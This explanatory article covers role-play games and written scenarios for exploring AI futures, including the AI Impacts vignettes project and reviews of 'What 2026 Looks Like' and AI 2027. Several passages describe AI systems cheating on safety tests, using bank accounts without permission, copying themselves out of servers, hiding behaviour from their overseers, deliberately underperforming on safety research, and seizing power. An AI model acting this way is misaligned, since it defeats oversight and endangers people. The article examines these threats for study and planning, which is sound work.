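# Role-play games and written scenarios as ways to explore the future of AI

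## What these methods are and how they differ from forecasts and formal models

Role-play games and written scenarios are two ways to explore how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive and how governments and companies might respond. In a game, people play those governments and companies, or the AI itself, and make their decisions. In a written scenario, an author describes a course of events. Both methods came to AI from military and business planning. Much of their appeal comes from the lack of data on a world with machines more capable than people, which leaves the usual prediction methods with little to work with.

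A scenario describes one way events could unfold, not necessarily the most likely one. In a scenario, for example, a Chinese laboratory might catch up with the best American AI models, and each government might take control of its leading AI companies, with neither willing to slow down unless the other does first.

A vignette is a scenario written as a short history, with specific dates, actors and events. One might begin in March 2028, when engineers at an American company find that their new model cheats on its safety tests. Their chief executive, who believes a Chinese rival is six weeks behind, releases the model anyway. In May, the White House learns from a newspaper that the model has been moving money between bank accounts it had no permission to use.

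In a role-play game, players make decisions as particular actors would, and the results shape the next round. For example, the player acting as US president might secretly order a cyberattack on a Chinese data centre. The facilitator, who runs the game, rolls dice and announces that the attack worked but left traces. The player acting as China's president then has ten minutes to choose a response. Game designers call the facilitator's ruling adjudication, and it can be based on written rules, dice or judgement.

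A tabletop exercise is a facilitated, discussion-based simulation, lasting hours, in which players respond to a developing scenario. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, 2026) describes small groups working under time pressure on situations that are hard to reproduce in a classroom, such as disasters and cyberattacks. In an AI version, ten officials hear that an AI system has copied itself out of a company's servers, and they have forty minutes to agree on advice for the president. The facilitator then hands out a second bulletin that makes half the advice obsolete.

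Role-play games and tabletop exercises overlap. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) class their own role-play game as a tabletop exercise, but players in other tabletop exercises may appear as themselves. The paper places tabletop exercises between decision games, in which players spend an hour or two answering questions about a prompt, and full-scale wargames, which can run for more than a week and take a year to plan.

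### Where the methods came from

In 1811 Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian official, devised a war game on a sand table. According to *German War Gaming* (Vego 2012), neither side knew the other's moves. Players submitted orders to an umpire, who worked out casualties from tables and told each commander only what he would have known in the field. Reisswitz's son moved the game onto a map in 1824, and the chief of the Prussian general staff called it "training for war" rather than a game.

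A dispute followed over adjudication, or how to decide the results of players' moves, and it continues in AI games. The Prussian rules covered nearly every contingency, which made play so slow that many officers disliked it. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the written rules and letting experienced umpires decide. Games became more popular, but their results then depended on the umpire's beliefs about war.

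The results of war games also depended on what the organisers left out. From 1897 Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff, used games to rehearse an invasion of France through neutral Belgium, and they routinely ended with the French army surrounded. Vego writes that Schlieffen did not consider the political and economic consequences of crossing Belgium in any of these games, though some sources hold that he saw the problem and misjudged the British. In 1914 the invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the war.

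In the 1950s, players in games at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, began to represent governments instead of armies. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (Goldhamer and Speier, 1959) describes a procedure that RAND's social scientists had spent five years developing. *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959) reports that RAND's experimenters soon stopped assigning numbers to political and economic factors because the numbers oversimplified the world. Bloomfield helped to run a game in 1958 about a coup in Poland. Some of its ten teams represented groups of African, Asian and Latin American countries, because the organisers expected the crisis to reach the United Nations. He valued such games for teaching and for testing the premises behind a plan. He called the notion that they could predict the future "the ultimate temerity", partly because nothing guaranteed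 that Americans playing foreigners would react as those foreigners would.

Scenarios also originated at RAND, where Herman Kahn, then a young defence analyst, started telling short stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Art Kleiner, in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, traces the name "scenarios" to Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's acquaintances in the film business. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined them as attempts to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", and insisted that they were not a predictive device.

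The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell brought the idea into business. Wack, who led that work, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. They rest on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company most needs them. In September 1972, his team showed Shell's top management two families of futures. In one, oil producers would hold back supply and prices would jump around 1975. In the other, enough oil would somehow become available. Prices jumped in the autumn of 1973.

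Shell's experience is the founding success story of scenario planning, but the scenarios had limited influence within the company. Even Wack, who was describing his own department's work, reports that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios before the crisis. Kleiner adds that the company often seemed to ignore later ones. The method had also changed since its early use at RAND. Kahn's scenarios were paths from the present to some event. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, points out that Wack's were alternative end states, and the steps that led to them mattered less. Recent AI vignettes are closer to Kahn's scenarios.

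Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, made the case for bringing role-play to AI. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, goes through the available tools and finds something wrong with each. Novels and films are abundant, but they must entertain, which pulls them towards extremes. Books by experts argue well and predict badly. Surveys of experts tell what people think and not why, and all the answers could be off in the same direction. Trend lines break when a technology jumps. Role-play could draw on all of these and let experts and outsiders work through a future together, yet hardly anyone was doing it in a realistic way. (The argument is older than the chapter's date: it led directly to Intelligence Rising, a game whose first structured version dates from 2019.)

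*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) collects from earlier writers the conditions under which role-play suits a question. The outcome should depend on the interacting decisions of several actors, whose options nobody can list in advance. Large organisations may have to work together. Big changes should be likely, since small ones can be extrapolated, and the decision-makers should be in conflict. A contest between two governments and a handful of companies over a new technology meets all these conditions, so role-play is reasonable to try there, though this doesn't show that it works.

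### One question, four methods

One example is the question of how an AI race between the United States and China would end. The premise is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than people. This example assumes that a race happens anyway.

A forecast is a statement about the future with a probability or range that can be scored once the outcome is known. The question must be narrow enough to have a clear answer, such as whether two named countries will sign a treaty limiting AI development by the end of 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives this a 20% chance. The Brier score, a common measure, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster scores 0.04 if there is no treaty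 and 0.64 if there is one, and lower is better. A treaty would not prove the 20% wrong, because events with a 20% chance sometimes happen. But if fifty of a hundred events forecast at 20% happened, that would show the probabilities were much too low. The forecast omits nearly everything a negotiator would want to know, such as who proposed the treaty, what they gave up for it and why the other side believed them.

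A formal model uses equations or code to derive outcomes from stated assumptions, and can be rerun with different assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race and concludes that each country's fear that the other will get there first will dominate its reasoning, however bad the shared danger. A much simpler version of the paper's model shows how this can happen.

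Let *G* be what a country gains by winning and *L* what it loses by coming second. Let *p* be the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, and *D* the damage this would do to each country, whoever built the AI. If the rival will build the AI regardless, racing and winning is worth *G* − *pD*, and holding back is worth −*L* − *pD*. The advantage of racing is therefore *G* + *L*, because *pD* cancels out however large *D* is.

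The result can change if a country that holds back also takes the pressure off its rival, who then builds more carefully, so that the chance of catastrophe falls from *p* to *q*. The advantage of racing becomes *G* + *L* − (*p* − *q*)*D*. With *G* + *L* at 10, a fall in risk of 0.1 and *D* at 200, that is 10 − 20, or −10, so a purely self-interested country would hold back. Published models also reach different conclusions. Swoboda (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Critics can show a model wrong by finding a mistake in the derivation or by showing that real governments do not meet its assumptions, but the algebra cannot settle which assumptions hold. A two-player model also leaves out third countries, frightened ministers and misread messages unless somebody adds them.

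A vignette of the same race would supply the minister and the message. It describes one complete path, with causes, but leaves out all the other paths and doesn't indicate how probable this one is. Readers can catch some errors immediately, such as a company training a model on more chips than it owns in the story. Other errors emerge when a date passes without the event described. Such a miss counts against the path only as a prediction, because the author can always reply, often correctly, that the event could have happened.

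A role-play game produces decisions that no single author planned, along with the players' reasons for them. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox reproduce the final state of one early game, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment stood at 17.1%, sources put the chance that a newly built human-level AI was safe at between 25% and 75%, and China was preparing a small city on Mars. The facilitator determined technological progress and the effects of the players' actions, so numbers like the 17.1% reflect one person's picture of the world and are not estimates.

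The claims people draw from a game can be tested, although it is hard to say what would show the game itself wrong, since a game is not itself a claim. Someone who concludes from a game that leaders will cheat on an AI treaty can run it again with other players and another facilitator, and can eventually compare the results with what leaders do. The Hoover Institution, which has been building an open archive of wargames, holds that games do not predict what will happen but can show why and how an outcome came about. That is certainly true of the outcome of the game itself, but separate evidence is needed to establish whether the same reasons would move a real president.

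Role-play games, written scenarios, forecasts and formal models can also inform one another. Elizabeth Bartels, who designs games professionally, recommends in War on the Rocks that sponsors plan from the start how a game will connect with modelling and other research. A game might reveal a decision nobody had considered, and a forecaster could then estimate how likely it is.

### The arithmetic of a detailed story

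A vignette about an AI race might have ten steps: a breakthrough, a theft, a government takeover and so on. Suppose each step is 80% likely, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is the product of the ten figures:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. The steps need not be independent, because each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. Twenty such steps give about 1%. For a ten-step story to be as likely as not, each step would have to be about 93% likely, which is a lot to ask of any claim about the politics of AI. Every further detail can only lower the total, even though (as psychologists have found) it may make the story feel more likely.

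Yet the 11% story may be the most likely single path. If each step has only two possible outcomes, with odds of 80 to 20 regardless of earlier steps, there are 1,024 possible paths. The path that takes the more likely outcome at every step has a probability of 10.7%, and each path with exactly one departure has a probability of 2.7%. So an author can pick the best-supported option at every step and still write a scenario that has an 89% chance of not happening. On the same assumptions, there is a 68% chance that at least eight of the ten steps happen as written. In practice that figure is too high, because an early surprise usually changes everything after it.

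A story can be useful even if it is very unlikely. Shell's planners made good use of one they thought nearly impossible, the "three-miracles" scenario, which spelled out what would have to be true for oil to stay plentiful. First, all the oil provinces had to yield the reserves needed by 1985. Shell's exploration staff gave each a 30% chance (for three independent provinces, the joint chance would be 2.7%). Second, producing countries had to pump oil they did not want to sell. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply. Many managers had been assuming this future without ever writing it down, so the scenario's low probability exposed a contradiction in their own plans. Wack reports that once they saw the details side by side, they grasped how disruptive the coming change would be.

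Writing out a scenario also brings up actors and decisions that abstract discussion misses. Kahn argues that analysts skip the details because no particular set seems especially worth working through, although even a few arbitrary cases would help. Someone writing about a crisis in Poland, for example, has to decide where the diplomats will meet, which may bring in governments other than Washington and Moscow. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026), the organisers' account of a pilot workshop on AI governance, reports that giving each story fixed roles and stated assumptions reduced unproductive "what if" arguments, though it offers this as practical advice and not as a test of the method.

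Games go further because the author does not control the other players. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a 1987 essay, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020), that nobody, however rigorous, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent can think of some of those things. Schlieffen's games also had opponents, yet nobody raised the matter of Belgium, so the benefit depends on who plays and what the organisers let them do.

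For all these purposes, a scenario has to be coherent and possible, but it does not have to be probable. Kahn and Wack both refused to attach probabilities to scenarios because they feared that people would read them as predictions. Millett, who worked on more than a hundred scenario projects, thinks they were too strict. He observes that planners say they treat all their scenarios equally, then drift towards the ones they like. During the dot-com boom, Kleiner helped an internet provider write four scenarios, three of them very optimistic and one, called "Gruel", in which investment dried up. The group would not pay attention to Gruel, and the company no longer exists. Giving each scenario a probability, with reasons, might have forced the group to discuss it. The probability would have to be for something broad, such as "funding dries up", rather than for a ten-step account of how that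 happens.

### What a policy game is for

Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, sorts the games that inform policy into four kinds, as summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. System exploration games are used to learn how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. For example, chip engineers and diplomats might play through an export ban while the organisers record what each expects it to cause. In alternative conditions games, players face similar decisions in different circumstances, and the organisers compare their choices. Two countries' AI programmes might start level in one round, for instance, and a year apart in the next. In innovation games, players look for options that break with the status quo, such as a form of treaty inspection that no ministry has proposed. In evaluation games, the organisers judge what players do against a standard set beforehand,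 such as whether a team told the other side about a dangerous accident in time.

All four collect information for someone who has to make a policy, so a research game can succeed even if its expert players learn nothing. The product of a teaching game is what its players learn, and it can succeed without producing any new facts about the world.

The difference matters when people cite a game as evidence. Bartels warns that open-ended role-play may leave players firmly believing things that are "not actually correct", and recommends a discussion afterwards to correct them. She also observes that new military ideas have come from running a game many times with varied set-ups and roles, in some cases over decades.

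Intelligence Rising mixes the two purposes. Its designers describe it as primarily a teaching game, but they also draw strategic lessons from 43 sessions of it, including that AI capabilities may change rapidly and transform society. However, they deliberately sped up the game's timeline, in part to make play more dramatic, and they say they remind players of this bias in every debrief. The rapid AI progress that players see in such a game reflects its designers' assumptions.

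## The AI Impacts Vignettes Project

On 25 and 26 June 2021, AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast the future of AI, held an open online workshop for writing vignettes. Katja Grace and Daniel Kokotajlo organised it. Kokotajlo had worked at AI Impacts and was by then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which supported the work. He went on to OpenAI and later led the team that wrote AI 2027. In his announcement, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he credits the idea to John Salvatier and thanks participants in a trial day held some months before.

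Participants did not need literary talent or realistic views, and anyone who did not want to write could come just to criticise. Kokotajlo recommended Friday for people attending for work and Saturday for people attending for fun. Each day involved about six hours of writing, reading other people's stories and pointing out the implausible parts. His sample objections included "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" and the question of why and how twenty nations would come to promise each other not to build "agent AI", meaning AI that pursues goals by acting in the world.

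AI Impacts set out five purposes in *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). The first was to check that abstract views about AI, especially predictions of extinction and proposals for a safe outcome, could be turned into plausible stories. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone, for example, should be able to describe one way it might happen. AI Impacts also hoped that thinking through particular cases would give people better intuitions, and that themes would recur across the stories and deserve wider thought. The last two purposes were to make people's thinking less biased by filling out the range of plausible futures with examples, and to build a collection that others could use.

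An author following the project's method writes a draft, asks for comments on its realism, and revises it, repeating the process until the objections subside. Drafting requires the author to be specific. Instead of writing "the government will step in," the author has to decide which official signs which order and how the company's lawyers respond.

Readers comment on drafts because no author knows enough about chips, Congress and Chinese politics to get all three right. Suppose that in one draft AI replaces America's programmers and translators, and unemployment rises by five percentage points. A reader who knows the labour market will object that five points is more than eight million people, several times the number who work in those two jobs. The author then has to revise the draft, and lowering the figure may not be enough, because the president in chapter four lost an election over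 unemployment. The changes can introduce new mistakes, so there are further rounds of comments.

### A talk from 2028

The day after the workshop, johnswentworth (2021) published *The Language of Bird*, a story that had come out of it. The story is written as a short talk at a 2028 conference for Python programmers. The speaker introduces Bird, a programming language based on the discovery that the brain represents concepts in fairly tidy mathematical structures, which the language copies. A programmer can import "bookshelf" and get what a person means by a bookshelf, along with what goes on one and where to find it.

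In the story, Bird solves an old problem. Someone who trains a machine to put a strawberry on a plate has to give it a measurable goal, and the machine may score well without doing what the person wanted. In Bird, the goal means what the person meant by it, so the machine puts the strawberry on the plate. But it might kill someone on the way, since the goal did not mention avoiding that. Programmers therefore use Bird mainly for smart contracts, agreements that software carries out, because laws and norms already restrain the people who sign them. An AI system would need an instruction such as "do what I mean", and nobody in 2028 has the mathematics for it, partly because it involves a system that refers to itself.

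The author did not think this future was likely. He would expect something like it if his own research went far better than he expected, people adopted it quickly, and most other AI research stalled.

The story has nine comments but no revision history. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wrote five of the comments, and johnswentworth wrote the other four in reply. Byrnes doubted that a goal would stay whole. A machine might split "Name a three-digit prime number" into several goals: name one number, make it prime, and give it three digits. A line of thought that served one of these goals and ignored the rest could then prevail. In reply, johnswentworth suggested giving every part a veto. Byrnes also worried about machines that do original research, because they would have to form concepts missing from the library, and their goals might shift as they did so.

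His next objection was harder to answer. A computer could learn what "Alice is following human norms" means by watching Alice. But its makers need it to learn what "I am following human norms" means, so they would have to label the computer's own behaviour as good or bad, and they can only label what they notice. The computer would learn to follow human norms as far as the humans can tell, and it could do that by hiding things.

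In reply, johnswentworth proposed a way for a model to contain itself without an endless series of smaller copies. A map lying on the floor of the room it depicts should show a map, which should show a smaller map, and so on. In his scheme, the inner map appears once and then refers to itself. He conceded that aiming such a model at a goal was a further step, and that he did not know the best way to add actions.

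These objections mostly concern a gap that the story already admits, but they suggest the gap is larger and make the speaker's hope of closing it within a few years look optimistic. A smaller objection called for a rewrite. Byrnes pointed out that concepts are fuzzy, so a contract in Bird could not simply require someone to put a strawberry on a plate. It would have to list the documents and camera footage to feed in, and their order, and require Bird to assign a probability above 99% that the person had tried in good faith. In reply, johnswentworth said this was basically what he had meant. The story would be better if it included this detail, because someone would then have to choose the footage, and the two parties to a dispute would want different footage. Such disagreements might undermine the speaker's cheerful claim that contracts finally do what people want.

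None of the nine comments is about history. Nobody asked who paid for Bird, why businesses trusted it or what could have stalled the rest of AI research for seven years, though nothing did. Kokotajlo's sample objections were about governments and treaties, but two researchers who work on controlling AI's goals chose to discuss how to do that.

### Which futures get written

AI Impacts admitted to having "no particular systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection of scenarios". Authors wrote what occurred to them, and johnswentworth wrote about his own research succeeding. The authors also came from a narrow group. Kokotajlo advertised on LessWrong, a forum whose members had been discussing the dangers of AI for years, and *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same readers.

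AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) combines the project's drafts with other stories written to understand the future of AI and with mainstream entertainment. The staff included whatever they judged plausible or evocative enough, and they found the mainstream works by asking on social media. Many entries were unfinished, and the staff described their recommendation ratings as very rough and probably inconsistent.

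All this makes it harder to learn from recurring themes. If seven in ten stories feature an AI that copies itself out of a laboratory, that may be because many routes lead to that outcome, or because the seven authors read the same essay. Adding more stories also doesn't reduce bias if they all come from the same sort of author. For example, a hundred vignettes by people who expect catastrophe would teach readers mostly about catastrophe.

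Getting other people to write scenarios has proved difficult. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025) that the AI Futures Project, which he now runs, held a scenario contest and received about 15 entries, mostly poor. He particularly wanted detailed stories from people who think AI will go well, but knew of very few. He said many people at AI companies expect something like AI 2027 but are too busy making it happen to write about it. Which scenarios get published therefore depends on who has time to write as well as on what people believe.

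The Centre for Future Generations chose its scenarios more deliberately in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, giving priority to those most relevant to policymaking. Readers at least know the reason for the choice, but the most relevant scenarios may not be the most likely, and nobody can take a random sample of possible futures because there is no list of them.

Editors can still look for gaps. For example, they could sort stories by whether AI progress suddenly speeds up, whether governments take over the leading projects, and whether developers keep control of what they build. Yes-or-no answers give eight combinations. If forty stories covered only three of them, an editor could commission stories for the other five. AI Impacts had the beginnings of such a scheme, since visitors could filter its collection by categories such as "fast takeoff" (a very rapid rise in AI's abilities) and "government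 project".

### What a single story can do

One plausible story is enough to show that an abstract view can be made concrete, so checking the view does not require a representative collection of stories. Failing to write a plausible story is weaker evidence that it can't be, since the author may just lack imagination.

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the AI Futures Project argues at length for concreteness. People who call for democratic, multinational development of AI may find, when they try to write down how it would happen, that they approve of democracy but have no plan. People who want to beat China to human-level AI can leave what America would do with a one-year lead out of a slogan, but they have to decide it when they write a scenario. The essay takes this question from the writer Gwern. America could hack the Chinese programme, sell China the technology or simply enjoy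 the economic growth until China catches up.

The essay's best example comes from the group's own drafting. In a scenario about how the US government should act, the group wanted America and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI better than human programmers. They then noticed that a robust agreement would need ways to check compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. The discovery also changed their current policy priorities. Inspectors would need the same technology under many other treaties.

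The authors also admit that concreteness has drawbacks. Writing something down can make people more confident while they remain confused about whatever they skipped. People may also fixate on one story and neglect the others, so the authors recommend looking for policies that would work in many futures. They treat a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid, which does not entitle the firm to the contract.

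Writing scenarios can also help two people find out where they disagree. In Sun's interview, Kokotajlo describes writers comparing dated scenarios, even one-page ones, to find the point where they diverge. The scenarios might agree for three years, after which one describes an explosion in machine intelligence and the other describes gradual economic change. The writers then know what to argue about and roughly when they will find out who was right. At later exercises, he and his colleagues gave people three hours to write, then taped the scenarios to a wall in order of how fast events moved in them.

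### When the critics stop objecting

An author with limited time can reasonably stop revising when the objections subside, but this is a poor test of realism. If each critic independently has a 30% chance of spotting a particular mistake, the probability that ten critics all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. But if the mistake is something that everyone in the group believes, they will all miss it, however large the group is.

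Critics may also be quiet because they are busy. In a comment on Kokotajlo's LessWrong announcement, Donald Hobson posted a vignette in which AI becomes so good at producing ideologies that research institutes fill with ideologues and neighbours fight small civil wars. Chips get worse, and people forget how to build such AI. After many stagnant years, the culture is ready for science again. This future is odd and interesting, but there is plenty to object to. For instance, a country that kept its scientists would soon have an enormous advantage over the rest. Nobody replied to Hobson, so his story would count as finished after one draft if the project's rule were read literally.

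An author can also avoid objections by removing the details that attract them, such as a date, a budget or a named ministry. Writing "governments respond" is safer than saying which government does what. The stopping rule can therefore reward the vagueness that drafting was supposed to remove. Sometimes the author runs out of ideas while critics still have objections. In *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which grew out of the workshop, Kokotajlo admits that he found his story implausible at numerous points but moved on because he could not think of anything better.

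To test whether a story is realistic, the AI Futures Project recommends asking whether its world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. This helps writers notice problems such as treaties that countries sign and never try to escape. But a reader of its essay objected that leaders also act from ego and whim, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could shift American policy without changing anybody's incentives. The essay allows irrational behaviour if the author explains it, but people can behave irrationally in reality without any such explanation. In judging the contest entries, Kokotajlo relied on his own sense of plausibility. He marked down a story in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance, although he conceded that it could happen.

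It would help to invite critics who disagree with the author about the basics, such as a chip engineer who expects progress to stall or a diplomat who has watched treaties fail. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a later event that tried giving critics a more precise job. Participants wrote a story in five stages, ending in superintelligence, and discussed it in groups of three. Readers imagined that the story had come true up to a given stage and said when they would then expect superintelligence. If a reader who had expected it in 2045 now agrees with the author on 2030, they disagree about the stages already past and can stop arguing about the ending.

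Nearly all of the 23 feedback survey respondents said the event was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion, although the method relies on discussion to correct the writing. Their satisfaction is not evidence that the stories became more accurate. Romeo Dean and a colleague, who ran a modified version, dropped the questions about each other's scenarios and thought this was an improvement. They added forecasts of AI test scores, which they could check against the results at the end of January 2025.

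When AI Impacts last updated its account of the Vignettes Project, on 6 August 2022, it called the project ongoing and reported two small workshops, but gave no figures on how many stories had been criticized and revised. In Sun's interview, Kokotajlo called his memory of the workshop "pretty rusty" but recalled that people had understood the task in different ways. Some, like him, wrote dated timelines that began in the present. Many others wrote ordinary fiction, something like a day in 2035 when a woman talks to her AI husband. Critics can learn little from such a story about how the world got there.

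Kokotajlo thought he learned from writing his scenario year by year. It made him consider how chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to be dull and that customers would then demand more personality. He estimated that turning his workshop draft into "What 2026 Looks Like" took roughly another two months of half-time work.

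## Two written scenarios checked against events: "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI 2027

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 as if the previous ones had happened as described. He expected real events to diverge from his account quickly. He wrote that anyone who later held this against him should produce their own vignette from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

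In the story, companies spend 2022 and 2023 training ever larger models, and excitement about chatbots becomes excessive. Disappointment follows in 2024, while governments and political campaigns learn to use AI for propaganda. By 2025 the best results come from letting models work for longer, in groups that Kokotajlo called "bureaucracies". Useful AI assistants do not arrive until 2026, by which time the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censors and chatbots.

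Several people have compared the essay with events. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was by then working with Kokotajlo on the sequel, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then listed the exceptions. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the claims about 2022 to 2024 one by one. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the whole essay with Kokotajlo.

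| Year | Claim in the story | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn enough to recover training costs within about a year | Right | OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion by the end of 2023, according to Collier |
| 2023 | "The hype is insane now" | Too vague to score | *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* counts a similar line about 2022 as a prediction, but offers no measure of hype |
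| 2024 | The largest training run takes about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Roughly right | A reader of *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* pointed to the model Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | America and China are fighting over chips, with export controls | Right | American controls began in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong | Seven opened from 2022 to 2024, none able to make the most advanced chips, according to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* |
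| 2024 | Chatbots have already won most of their likely users, so growth slows | Wrong | *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* lists this among the worst misses |
| 2024 | AI boosts much of the political content Americans read | Probably wrong | Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this", though nobody has good data |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Right, but too late | An AI did well against people in late 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten |
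| 2025 | Developers care more about running models for longer than about making them bigger | Right | Collier singles this out as a success |
| 2025 | Safety researchers tempt AI systems into treachery and get confusing results | Right | This happened a lot in 2025, according to Collier |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right | Collier and Kokotajlo agree |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four ideological territories | Wrong | Kokotajlo conceded to Collier that many leftists still use X |

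The reviewers disagree about one of Kokotajlo's boldest predictions, that in 2024 companies would train nothing substantially bigger and would spend their money refining the models they had. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* ranks this among his most impressive predictions. Collier counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo accepted the correction. Both verdicts are defensible because Kokotajlo never said how much bigger counted as "substantially" bigger.

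Some of the marks are too harsh. Alexander and Collier both fault Kokotajlo for putting the chip war in 2024 instead of 2022. But the story has the two countries "in a full-on chip battle now", which describes a fight already in progress, as it was by 2024. Kokotajlo is also hard on himself about the economy. He told Collier that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread, and gave as an example his claim that AI would not yet have accelerated growth by 2026. Yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, saw no large effect on GDP or employment as late as October 2026, so the original claim looks right. The essay was wrong about the 2024 election, which it mentions in passing as "Harris' election". Kamala Harris did become the Democratic candidate, three years after he wrote, but she lost.

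*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* covers 35 claims. Its yearly rows add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (The printed totals for the last two groups, 8 and 6, are addition errors.) Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were fully right, as were five of the ten about 2023 and seven of the sixteen about 2024. The grader spent about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Technical claims did better than claims about society, and when Kokotajlo misjudged AI's abilities, he tended to underestimate them.

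Kokotajlo also predicted some outcomes correctly but got their causes wrong. In the story, companies get capable AI agents by training language models to play games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough. In reality, they trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic about the business side, since processing video is expensive and few customers would pay more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft with them. This mistake matters more in a vignette than it would in a forecast such as "useful agents by 2026", because a vignette is meant to get the causes right as well as the outcome.

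Kokotajlo disclosed in a later note that AI takes over the world in his unfinished draft for 2027, which never appeared in the story. He worried that readers who expected advanced AI to take another twenty years had found the essay reasonable without noticing where it was heading. When one such reader objected to his longer-term expectations, Kokotajlo asked whether the reader disagreed about anything before 2026. The argument then moved to whether machines could dismantle the planet Mercury without violating thermodynamics.

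### The sequel

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 in a public dispute and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Alexander. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

The AI 2027 team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and started again. The new version ended in catastrophe, and they later added a more hopeful ending that branches off from the same events. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

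AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company slightly ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its AI agents are impressive but unreliable. In 2026 its model Agent-1 speeds up the company's research, China starts merging its AI companies into one national effort, and junior programmers struggle to find work. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. By March, Agent-3 can outperform the best human programmers. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, but its goals differ from OpenBrain's, and it plans to build a successor loyal to itself.

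In AI 2027, the safety team finds evidence, though not proof, that Agent-4 may be deceiving them. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to its internal workings, which suggests it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and in October a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with China two months behind.

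In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps going. Agent-4's successors gain the trust of the government, automate the economy, and in 2030 kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but a very small group of them has most of the power. The authors wrote this ending as the most likely way for things to turn out tolerably from a bad starting point, and they do not endorse it as a plan.

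### The models beside the story

The plot of AI 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which the team expresses as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September.

Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI does not speed up in the story. So a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress (10 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 5.5, times as fast. AI 2027 includes other limits on progress too. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the world's best programmers, each working at thirty times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as before because experiments still have to wait for chips.

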